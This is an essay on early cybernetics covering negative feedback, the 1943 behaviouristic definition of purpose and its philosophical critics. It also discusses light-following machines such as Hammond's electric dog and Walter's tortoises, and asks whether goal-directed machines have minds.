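# Goal-directed machines in early cybernetics, and whether minimal agency implies a mind

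## Cybernetics and the question its machines raised

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the United States and Britain during the 1940s, among mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists who suspected that a gun correcting its own aim and a hand reaching for a pencil work on the same principle. Some of them built small machines to test the idea. One rolled toward lamps, another recovered its balance after a disturbance, and another found its way through a maze. The builders knew every part of these machines, but onlookers, and sometimes the builders themselves, described them as having purposes, making choices and even recognising themselves. People disagreed about whether these descriptions were literally true, and philosophers still disagree about what a machine would need for them to be true.

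The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) derived it from the Greek word for a steersman, for two reasons. The steering engines of ships were among the earliest and best-developed feedback devices, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had written the first significant paper on feedback in 1868, about the governors that hold a steam engine to a steady speed. "Governor" is a Latin corruption of the same Greek word. According to the Cybernetics Society, Soviet writers later extended the term to computation, operational research and the modelling of brains, while Americans for some years limited it to the engineering of feedback controllers. The people who built the early machines used the word in Wiener's wide sense, which included animals.

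### Feedback

Feedback means that some of a system's output returns to it as input. In negative feedback, the returning signal opposes what the system is already doing. A room thermostat is an everyday example. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating up when the room falls below it and down or off when the room rises above it. The thermostat responds to the difference between the actual and chosen temperatures, and its response reduces that difference. Nobody has to foresee whether the cold will come from a frost or an open window, because the thermostat responds in the same way to either.

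Positive feedback adds to the signal instead of correcting it. If a thermostat were wired backwards, so that it turned up the heat as the room got warmer, the temperature would climb until the furnace reached its limit. Positive feedback is useful in electrical amplifiers, for instance, but it does not hold anything to a target, so the argument over purpose in machines is about negative feedback.

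Wiener also gave the negative loop a mathematical form. Let X be the input, and let a motor multiply whatever reaches it by A. The loop takes the motor's output, multiplies it by a factor λ and subtracts the result from X. If Y is what then reaches the motor, Y = X − λAY, and the output is

AY = AX / (1 + λA).

Engineers liked feedback because it makes performance nearly independent of the load on the motor and of the motor's own weaknesses. With λ = 1 and A = 10, the output is 10/11 of X, or about 0.91. If the motor's strength is halved, so that A = 5, the output drops only to 5/6, about 0.83, whereas without the loop it would have dropped by half.

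Feedback can also make a system unstable. In a real device, A depends on how fast the signal changes, because every part takes time to respond, and a late correction can push the wrong way. Where λA reaches −1, the denominator in the same formula becomes zero, and the system can break into oscillation. A badly designed thermostat makes a house swing between too hot and too cold in this way.

### Why the disciplines met

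Wiener wanted to work across disciplines before he had a specific problem to work on. In the 1930s and early 1940s he attended monthly dinners on scientific method that the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth ran at Harvard Medical School, and the two agreed that the best opportunities in science lay in the neglected areas between established fields. Wiener wrote that if a physiological problem is essentially mathematical, ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get no further with it than one would.

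During the Second World War, aircraft were so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict this position from the plane's past course. A pilot under fire zigzags, but only within limits, because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. On the ground, a human gun-pointer was usually part of the aiming system too. They therefore needed a mathematical description of how people steer and aim, and they concluded that feedback was extremely important in voluntary movement. The predictor never became a working weapon, but *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces to it Wiener's idea of purpose as action that closes the gap between a present and an intended state, which he published with Rosenblueth and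 Bigelow in 1943.

If voluntary movement depends on feedback, it should fail in the ways feedback systems fail. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes a patient reaching for something overshoot, swing back and overshoot again until the movement becomes an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Physicians also knew of the opposite fault, too little feedback. When late syphilis destroys the nerves that carry signals about the position of the legs, the patient can barely coordinate a step despite having strong muscles, and totters if blindfolded.

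A match of symptoms is suggestive, but it could be only a good analogy. Wiener and Rosenblueth looked for quantitative evidence in 1946, in experiments on cats with severed spinal cords. A tap on a loaded thigh muscle set it contracting in a steady rhythm. They calculated a rhythm of about 13.9 beats a second from measurements of single nerve impulses, using the methods engineers use on unstable control systems. This was in the right range, since the observed rhythms ran from 7 to 30 beats a second and mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which seems generous given the spread, but he also said that the work had been rushed and needed confirming.

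British researchers arrived at similar ideas separately. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, describe how the government, which had little use for biological research in wartime, gave biologists some training in electronics and put them to work on radar and communications, where they came to see a radar set as a kind of artificial sense organ. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who studied gunnery and tank controls, proposed in 1943 that the mind is a machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. He died in a cycling accident in 1945, aged 31. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, points to a 1940 paper in which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained adaptation by a mechanism that responds to its own success or failure. Ashby called it a "functional circuit" and only later recognised it as feedback.

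### The Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

The American group met under the patronage of the Josiah Macy Foundation. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists ten meetings between 8–9 March 1946 and 22–24 April 1953, nine in New York and the last in Princeton. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, chaired them. The participants included Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Walter Pitts, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Heinrich Klüver, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and one philosopher, F. S. C. Northrop, who rarely spoke after the first meeting. The word "cybernetics" first appeared in the title at the seventh conference, in 1950, after which Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending.

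The participants never settled how far they could talk about minds. In 1951 the animal researcher Herbert Birch proposed that true communication, unlike mere behaviour, involves anticipation and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were ambiguous "mentalist" notions with no place in their science. A year later, Bigelow and Pitts pressed Ashby to explain in what sense his machine could be said to learn. Robots took up less of the programme than the public image of cybernetics would suggest. They account for at most five of some fifty discussions in a count by the historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy, reproduced by the American Society for Cybernetics. McCulloch wrote in his summary of the series that the most notable agreement was that the members had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

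The Ratio Club was smaller and younger. John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, founded it as a dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he barred professors so that nobody would defer to rank. According to Husbands and Holland's reconstruction, the club met 37 times between 14 September 1949 and 27 November 1958, nearly always in a hospital basement after a meal and beer. Its 21 members included Ashby, the mathematician Alan Turing, the physicist Donald MacKay, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and Grey Walter, a physiologist who recorded the electrical activity of the brain. Several members had designed radar or broken codes. Most worked on the brain, and none were social scientists. At a meeting in December 1952, MacKay gave a talk on the perils of self-awareness in machines.

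The two groups knew each other well. McCulloch gave the Ratio Club's opening talk, which disappointed most of the members, and four of them later went to Macy meetings as his guests, including Ashby in 1952 and Walter in 1953. Asaro says that the British club, unlike the American conferences, was interested in building working machines, and he credits its meetings with the most famous of them, Walter's light-seeking robots, known as tortoises. That credit is doubtful, because Asaro himself dates the building of the tortoises to 1948–49, and the club did not meet until September 1949. Ashby's machine had been running for a year and a half by then, but the club gave both men an expert audience.

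### The machines

Five devices come up repeatedly in the argument over purpose and mind. The oldest predates the name "cybernetics".

- **1912, the electric dog.** The American inventors John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner built a wheeled box that turned toward a lamp and followed it.
- **1948, the homeostat.** Ashby coupled four electrical units that changed their own connections after a disturbance until they found a stable arrangement. The University of Illinois Archives date the first successful test to March of that year.
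- **1948–49, the tortoise.** Walter's small robot wandered about, approached moderate light, and turned away from strong light and from obstacles.
- **1950, the conditioned-reflex circuit.** Walter's CORA, as Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, explains, came to respond to a neutral signal after repeated pairing with an effective one, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell.
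- **About 1950, the maze machine.** Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories built a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error and took the learned route on its next run.

### Four claims and three senses of "imply"

In September 1949, in the same week as the first Ratio Club dinner, McCulloch spoke to a meeting of psychiatrists and neurologists in London. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) quotes the exchange that followed. Frederick Golla, who directed the institute where Walter worked, doubted that a mechanical account of neurosis could do without introspection. He said that living beings could "objectify themselves", which no machine would ever do. McCulloch replied that he had already shown that machines "can and do have ideas and purposes", so he thought it would not be very hard to design one with reflective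 knowledge of its own thinking.

In his reply, McCulloch moves from purposes to ideas and from ideas to self-knowledge as if each more or less followed from the one before. Someone could accept that a machine has purposes but deny that it has ideas or self-knowledge. Talking this way about a machine involves at least four different claims.

A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach or keep a particular state despite disturbances. This is a claim about behaviour, so anyone can test it by disturbing the system. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat turns up the heating to bring the room back to the set temperature. The thermostat therefore counts as goal-directed, whether or not it has an inner life.

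An agent acts for a goal, so its behaviour is something it does and not merely something that goes on inside it. Minimal agency is the least that this requires, and philosophers disagree about what that is. They disagree, for example, about whose goal it has to be, since the householder chose the thermostat's setting of 20 degrees.

Beliefs concern how things are and can be false, while desires concern how things are to be and can go unsatisfied. "Mind" here is the general term for such states, including perception, whether or not anyone feels them. Most of what a person believes is not conscious at any given moment. For example, a person can believe all day that Paris is in France without once thinking of Paris.

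Experience, technically called phenomenal consciousness, is a separate matter. A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to be in pain.

Wiener gave the example of picking up a pencil. Once a person decides to do so, the nervous system receives continuous reports of how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance stage by stage. Wiener noted that this part of the action is "not in full consciousness" and that the reports may be conscious or unconscious. Negative feedback can evidently guide movement without being felt. But here it operates in a person who has other experiences, so the example cannot settle whether the same feedback loop in a machine made of valves and relays would be accompanied by any experience.

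According to Boden, the attributes Walter hoped to build into a machine included goal-seeking, curiosity, memory and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". He worded the last of these with some care. Unpredictability is a modest requirement that a pair of dice would meet, but if a newspaper left out the qualifier, the item would become a claim about agency or mind.

"Imply", like "purpose", is ambiguous. The claim that minimal agency implies a mind may mean that every agent, however simple, must have a mind. A single mindless agent would refute this, so it matters a great deal what counts as an agent.

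Or the speaker may mean only that agency is evidence of mind. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the behaviour's probability in a system with a mind to its probability in a system without one. If mindless mechanisms produce the behaviour just as readily, the ratio is 1 and the behaviour is not evidence either way. A counterexample weakens this kind of claim without refuting it, and how much it does so depends on how common such cases are.

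Minimal agency can also be seen as the first step on a continuum. On this view, a thermostat need not have a mind, but a machine with richer senses, more goals, memory and learning eventually would. There may be no point in asking where on the continuum minds begin. A critic of this view has to name something minds need that no amount of added feedback and learning would supply.

Each of these questions can be asked about belief and desire or about experience, and the answers may differ. A philosopher might hold that every agent must have something like beliefs, but still think that agency is poor evidence that the agent feels anything.

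## Negative feedback as a definition of purpose

In the seven-page article *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (January 1943) argued that a machine can have a purpose. They defined purpose by what an object does, regardless of what it is made of or whether it has an inner life. They reserved "teleology", the traditional word for explaining things by their ends, for purposeful behaviour that negative feedback controls. Philosophers were still arguing with the article decades later, and according to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, it contains almost everything of substance that the cyberneticians had to say about teleology.

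### From the gun to the definition

The article grew out of the anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast a plane's position as much as 20 seconds ahead, the time a shell could take to reach it. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview about the project, Najafi and Galison (2003) describe how radar followed the plane while the predictor compiled statistics on its movements over the last several tens of seconds and extrapolated from them. The predictor began with no data for each new plane, because statistics from one pilot's run were of little use for forecasting another's. It never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. The officials who saw it were still impressed, and found it uncanny that a machine seemed to anticipate what a man was about to do.

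A gunner cannot ask an enemy pilot why his plane rocks from side to side every two seconds. The forecast of its path is the same whether the cause is a flaw in the plane's design, the pilot's handling or a periodic gust of wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane as one box with inputs and outputs. He then treated the Allied gunner the same way, although anyone could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) follows the idea from there to feedback in the human body generally, and then to a science meant to cover intention and learning. Wiener first ignored the inside of the box because he could not observe it, but the 1943 article made ignoring it a method.

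### The classes of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying an object. A functional study examines its structure and internal organisation. A behaviouristic study considers only the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings), its input (any outside event that modifies it) and the relations between the two. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They accept that this is too broad to be useful on its own, so they divide behaviour into classes, splitting one branch further each time.

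| Question | Branch they divide further | Branch they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active, such as a torpedo under power | Passive, such as a thrown object or a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful, such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism | Purposeless, such as a roulette wheel or a clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological", such as an amoeba following a source | Non-feedback, such as a frog striking at a fly |
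| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive, such as a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, such as the amoeba |

A cat that runs toward where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction, because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about space but not time. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guess that rats and dogs lack the nervous organisation for third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates them from humans.

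The table classes the frog's strike as non-feedback behaviour because it is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles before the movement ends. Yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would leave the non-feedback class empty. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses, and that a signal from the goal only has to start the frog's strike, whereas in other cases it goes on guiding the movement. This explains the frog but not another of the paper's examples, a machine set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light, because the signal from the lamp reaches only the person who aimed the machine.

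"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that behaviour could be classified in other ways, for instance by whether output is proportional to input. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow chose these divisions partly because they single out prediction, and partly because the same analysis fits machines and organisms. They did not claim that machines and organisms are alike inside. They noted that a television receiver of the time built its image from what amounted to a single cone, scanning about 20 million signals a second, while a human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side.

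### "May be interpreted"

Behaviour is purposeful, in the article's words, if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, the goal is collision with a ship.

The definition does not specify who does the interpreting or on what grounds. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the definition is vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, getting the glass to the mouth, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. The paper argues that the purpose in such a case is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It also gives this as the reason physiologists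 had been unable to explain voluntary movement. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but does not set off a purpose.

This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it fits poorly with the method. A person's awareness of what she is trying to do is neither input nor output as the paper defines them, and neither is the state of her brain. The paper justifies the word "purpose" with a case in which something is known about what happens inside the person, then applies the word to machines based only on their outward behaviour.

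"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not call every machine purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed at a final condition. A gun may also serve a purpose, but someone can fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to its performance. A target-seeking torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful" in this limited sense because pursuing a target is part of how it runs.

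Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thinks these examples confuse matters. He says a roulette wheel also has a purpose, since its owner would consider it a costly failure if it did not produce random numbers. He borrows a distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask between the purpose *for* which someone builds a thing and the purpose *of* the thing as an observer describes it. An archaeologist who digs up an unknown gadget and finds that it makes a flame can state only the purpose *of* it, and the behaviouristic method puts everyone in that position.

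### A goal that does not act from the future

Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. For example, an explosion at 12:05 would have to cause a torpedo to turn left at noon. The problem is worse if the torpedo misses, because then there is no explosion to cause the turn.

Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict the word "teleological" to behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's state at a given time and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. The error that makes a torpedo turn already exists when it turns, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, and its opposite is behaviour without such control. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates this kind of control with a toilet tank. Falling water lowers a float, the float opens a valve, water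 comes in and lifts the float, and the float closes the valve. The causes form a loop, but each one still comes before its effect.

The article also makes a stronger claim, that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds this needlessly radical and considers three readings. The authors may have been contrasting circular causes with one-way causes. They may have thought that talk of purposes only describes and does not explain. Or they may have held that causes belong to the functional study of an object and purposes to the behaviouristic study, so that asking whether a purpose causes anything mixes the two. Nahas prefers this last reading, which fits the article's closing sentence. If he is right, the question of backward causation does not arise, but the behaviouristic method cannot explain why the torpedo turned, because it excludes opening the torpedo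 and tracing the circuit.

### Overcorrection

An object can have negative feedback and a goal and still never arrive. A very simple rule is enough to show this. Let the error be the distance from the target, and suppose that each correction removes k times the present error. Then

next error = (1 − k) × present error.

Suppose the error is 8 at first, and each correction moves the object toward the target by k times the current error. With k = 0.5, the next errors are 4, 2 and 1, and they keep shrinking. With k = 1, one correction removes the whole error. With k = 1.5, the errors are −4, 2 and −1, where a minus sign means the object has passed the target. It overshoots each time, but by less. With k = 2, the error alternates between −8 and 8 forever. With k = 2.5, the errors are −12, 18 and −27, so each correction leaves the object further from the target, even though it is in the right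 direction.

In a real machine, delay can have the same effect as excessive strength in this rule. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers by the light of a moving target. It overshoots, the light turns it back more strongly, and it overshoots again, swinging wider each time until it misses the target.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares a machine with undamped feedback to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, which causes the purpose tremor that Rosenblueth had described to Wiener and Bigelow. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. When asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, he swings the glass more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found the likeness so vivid that they suggested that a main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They offered this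 as a hypothesis for physiologists and reported no test of it.

The sequence for k = 2.5 is awkward for the definition of purpose. Negative feedback governs every step and the target is always zero, but the object keeps moving further from it, so it fails the ordinary test of goal-directed behaviour. The patient is plainly trying to drink even though he fails too, and he can say so. Because the machine can't, an observer needs some other way to know what it was failing to do.

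### Taylor's objection and the car that follows a man

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that a perfectly static object "behaves", under the definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, if the things around it are moving. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* also uses the word "correlation" only once, without defining it. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, which is true of any two things.

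Najafi and Galison recount Taylor's counterexamples to the definition. A clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, so the definition gives no reason to deny that this was its purpose. Another counterexample is a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by. A third is a roulette wheel, the model of purposelessness, which tends toward a particular result once someone adds a lead weight to its rim. Taylor concluded that the definition ruled out nothing and did not overlap with any ordinary meaning of "purpose".

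The brick is the weakest of these examples, because it does not supply its own energy and the 1943 paper had already classed such behaviour as passive. The clock is harder to dismiss, because it is active and the wording of "purposeful" does not exclude it. The requirement of negative feedback does exclude it, since no mechanism in the clock corrects departures from a course toward breaking down at midnight. But the paper applied that requirement only to "teleological" behaviour, and left "purposeful" as the wider class.

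Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in October of the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They conceded more than they needed to by accepting as purposeful both the crooked roulette wheel and another of Taylor's examples, the magnetic compass needle, whose goal they took to be its resting position. They put these in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour and stressed that guided missiles and predictors are active. It is hard to see how they could then exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Von Glasersfeld calls the compass a particularly misleading example because the external magnetic field wholly determines where the needle settles, much as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane.

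Rosenblueth and Wiener's better argument was an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human driver. The man has to dodge in the same way in either case. The goal also doesn't have to be one that a designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes.

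The car example shows that "it is trying to hit him" can be a useful and testable description of a machine, but not that the description means the same thing when applied to a human driver. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask only how to analyse *behaviour*, and they stipulate that the behaviour is the same in both cases. Someone who thinks the driver's purpose consists partly in hatred of the man, or in a plan he made that morning, can agree with everything they say about the car.

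In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener had cleared up some of the difficulties and were right that he had offered no account of purpose himself. The account he then gave relied on the agent's desires and beliefs, in a broad sense that did not require consciousness. For example, if a chair collapses under a man, one may say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also observed that people do not have to infer their own purposes from their behaviour. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in a human purpose.

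He added that the thesis was not new. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in a 1917 paper, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. Nahas notes that Wiener, as a graduate student at Harvard, had known Perry, and places the 1943 article in a tradition of American behaviourists who tried to keep purpose as a scientific concept.

Wiener would probably not have accepted belief and desire as a stopping point. According to Najafi and Galison, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked him in November 1944 whether other supposedly mental states could be treated as intention had been. Wiener told him to send a list and said he would reduce each item to things that could be measured from outside, and Boring sent fourteen items.

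### Scheffler's cat

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems that people face even if they do not share Taylor's view of what purpose means. He returned to them in a 1963 book, which Tugby uses to set out the argument. In one example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out.

If the hole is empty, the cat is presumably still after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach a "definite correlation" with. Much goal-directed behaviour is like this. People look for keys that have fallen down a drain and prospect for gold where there is none. A definition that identifies the goal with an actual final condition leaves such behaviour without a goal.

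If the goal need not be reached, the same behavior fits many goals. A crouching cat may be waiting for a mouse or a bird, and what it has done so far is consistent with both. Anyone who hopes to explain purpose without already assuming something like it cannot choose between them by saying that the cat intends to catch a mouse.

A more promising repair is to define the cat's goal by what the cat *would* do. On this view, its goal is a mouse, even if none ever comes, because it would chase one that appeared and change course when the mouse did. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. Tugby adds the reverse case, in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would not chase it. The owner produces some salmon just as the mouse emerges, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. One could add "unless something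 interferes" to the claim about what the cat would do, but the list of possible interferences is endless, and defining interference as whatever stops the cat makes the claim trivially true.

Tugby doubts that this approach will succeed, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems that cannot be reduced to facts about what they would do. Accepting an irreducible property seems premature for machines, because an engineer who wants to know what a torpedo is pursuing can look inside it instead of only watching it.

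### What a stored target can answer

Wimsatt (1970) observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor and Scheffler directed their objections mainly at "black box" behaviourism and at the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. This suggests keeping the concept of feedback and giving up the black-box approach. On this view, an object has a goal if it contains a target value, compares what it senses with that value and acts to reduce the difference. Von Glasersfeld, following William Powers's work in the 1970s, describes feedback devices this way and says that the goal then lies neither outside the mechanism nor in the future.

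Defining purpose by negative feedback excludes Taylor's clock, brick and roulette wheel, because none of them compares anything with a target. It also excludes the compass needle, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had counted as purposeful. The definition still covers systems that fail to reach their goals. The object with k = 2.5 never reaches zero, but its mechanism still measures error from zero. The definition also solves Scheffler's problem of the missing goal, because a thermostat set to 20 degrees still contains that setting even if the house is too draughty to get above 15.

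A stored target helps less with the problem of several goals, because it specifies only a value of something the device senses. If a torpedo steers by magnetic fields, its target is a certain reading, and a decoy that produced the same reading would meet that target as well as a ship would. One can say that the torpedo's goal is the reading, which is definite but is not the goal people would ordinarily attribute to it. Identifying the ship as the goal requires appealing to the designer's intentions or to the conditions in which the torpedo normally runs. The cat raises the same question, and nobody knows where to look for its stored target.

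What counts as storing a target is also not entirely clear. In James Watt's governor, two spinning weights fly outward as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. No part of the governor records the desired speed. The engine settles at a speed that depends on the weights, the linkage and the rest of the engine. Tugby objects to theories of this kind on the grounds that simple goal-directed systems can hardly be said to have inner representations in any literal sense. A weaker requirement, that something in the device's own construction sets the target, would include the governor. But then the feedback would have to distinguish the governor from a marble in a bowl, and the target would do little to separate them.

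Taylor's complaint about meaning remains unanswered. A thermostat's setting of 20 degrees plays one role that a desire plays, since it specifies how things should be and the thermostat acts when they are different. Whether this is enough for a desire depends on what else desires require. The householder also chose the 20 degrees, so even someone who calls the setting a goal may deny that it is the thermostat's own. Hans Jonas, among others, criticized cybernetics along these lines.

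## Steering toward light: the electric dog and Grey Walter's tortoise

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used a target-seeking torpedo as their standard case of a machine with a purpose. Engineers had been planning such torpedoes since before the First World War, and Hammond and Miessner's lamp-following electric dog of 1912 was a by-product of that work. The biologist Jacques Loeb used the dog to argue that animals drawn to light need no mind to reach it. In the late 1940s, Grey Walter's tortoises also steered toward light, but they did much more than the dog with scarcely more parts.

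### The electric dog

Hammond got the idea from Loeb, who explained moths' flight into flames by physics and chemistry. On 2 March 1912 Hammond sent his employee Miessner a two-page letter with a rough sketch of a machine that would behave the same way. Cybernetic Zoo's *1912* reprints passages from Miessner's 1964 memoir, in which he complains that the two steering magnets in the sketch would always have pulled against each other. He says that he and a mechanic, Joseph Broich, had to design something quite different. Miessner and Hammond had long disputed who deserved the credit, so Miessner had a stake in this account. But his notebook for 11 March 1912 contains his own plan for a turntable that would keep a torpedo's light cells pointed at a searchlight.

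The finished dog was about three feet long and ran on three wheels. A motor drove the front two, and electromagnets turned the rear one to steer. The dog had two glass lenses at the front, each five inches across, with an upright screen between them. A cell of selenium, an element whose electrical resistance falls when light strikes it, sat behind each lens. Each cell controlled a relay, a switch that a small current can operate.

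If light reached either cell, the driving motor started. If the lamp was to the right, the screen shaded the left cell, and a magnet turned the rear wheel so that the dog swung to the right. Once the light reached both cells, the rear wheel straightened and the dog ran directly at the lamp. It moved at about three feet a second and needed a circle ten feet across to turn around. When the lamp was too far away to work the relays, the dog stopped. A switch reversed the driving motor to make the dog back away from the lamp.

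This is a coarse form of negative feedback on the dog's heading. Because each relay was either open or closed, the circuit could detect which side the lamp was on, but not how far to that side it was.

Hammond and Miessner intended the principle for weapons. An operator would guide a torpedo from the shore, and if an enemy ship shone a searchlight on it, the torpedo would turn toward the ship. A gyroscope kept the light cells facing out to sea so that the operator's own searchlight would not attract the torpedo. Miessner said in a February 1915 newspaper interview, reprinted on an earlier Cybernetic Zoo page also called *1912*, that the mechanism could be readjusted to pursue a dark object against a bright background instead, such as a battleship against the sky.

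### Loeb's argument from the dog

Loeb held that light forces an animal to turn. In his theory, stronger light on one side of the body changes the tension of the muscles on that side relative to the other. The animal therefore turns until both sides receive equal light, and its ordinary movements then carry it straight toward the source or, in some species, straight away from it.

The theory predicts that an animal with two lights in front of it will go to neither. If the lights are equally bright, it should move at right angles to the line that joins them. If they are not, its path should bend by an amount that depends on the difference. Bradley Patten tested this on blowfly maggots, which crawl away from light, and measured 2,500 of their trails. With equal lights, the average trail was within a tenth of a degree of the perpendicular. With a 25 per cent difference in brightness, the trails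 bent about 9 degrees toward the weaker light, and with a 50 per cent difference, about 20 degrees. It made almost no difference whether both lights were strong or both were weak.

Loeb used such findings against people who compared a moth at a lamp to a lost traveller who sees a lighted house. A traveller who saw two lighted houses would walk to one of them, not to a point between them that depended on how bright they were.

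In 1918 he used the dog as evidence for his argument. He wrote that the best proof that an animal's movement toward light is purely physical would be a machine that did the same thing, and that Hammond had now supplied one. He concluded that there was no more reason to attribute a sensation of brightness, pleasure or curiosity to the lower animals than to Hammond's machine.

The dog does show that two light cells, some relays and a motor are enough to follow a lamp. If such a box has no sensations, then following a lamp is poor evidence that a moth has any. But this doesn't show that the moth has none, just as a gramophone reproducing a song without feeling doesn't show that the singer felt nothing. Loeb also thought that the dog supported his account of how animals steer, because Hammond had based the design on that account. That seems to weaken the support, since a machine built to a theory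 will tend to behave as the theory predicts. Patten's maggots are better evidence for the account because nobody designed them to fit it.

Oddly, Miessner thought Loeb was saying something quite different about moths. In explaining the dog, he wrote that a moth with light on only one side feels something like pain and turns until the pain stops. He said the dog's selenium cells operated relays, while the moth's cells operated a nervous apparatus for producing pain. Loeb quoted a magazine version of this description, but his quotation doesn't mention pain. The two men agreed about the dog's circuit and behavior, so no further experiment on the dog could have settled which of them was right about the moth.

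For some years after this, light-following machines were mostly entertainment. Boden mentions a French "Philidog", shown at a Paris radio exhibition in 1929, which followed an electric torch until the torch came too near its nose, and then barked.

### Two cells and seven ways of behaving

Walter wanted to learn about the brain, but he estimated that it had ten billion cells, and no one could build a model with that many parts. So he asked whether the brain's elaborate behaviour might depend less on the number of its units than on how richly they connect. Holland points out in *The first biologically inspired robots* that Walter considered this hypothesis testable, because a model with two or three richly connected parts was easy to make.

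Walter calculated that a thousand elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 different ways. One way to get a figure of that size is to suppose that each element either does or does not drive each of the others. There are then about a million possible connections, each present or absent, which gives about 2^1,000,000 arrangements, or roughly 10^300,000. He thought that even if most of these were useless or fatal, there would be more than enough left for the behaviour of any creature.

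He then counted seven ways that a creature with only two cells, A and B, could behave if activity in A produced behaviour *a* and activity in B produced behaviour *b*.

| State of the two cells | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither is active | None |
| Only A is active | *a* |
| Only B is active | *b* |
| Both are active, independently | *a* and *b* mixed together |
| A drives B | *b*, under the control of A |
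| B drives A | *a*, under the control of B |
| Each drives the other | *a* and *b* in alternation |

Walter observed that someone could identify the first four states by watching the creature, but would have to operate on it to identify the last three, "dissecting out the arrows" between its cells. The method of the 1943 article was designed to exclude the inside of an object, so if Walter was right, it could miss differences in organisation even in a creature with two cells.

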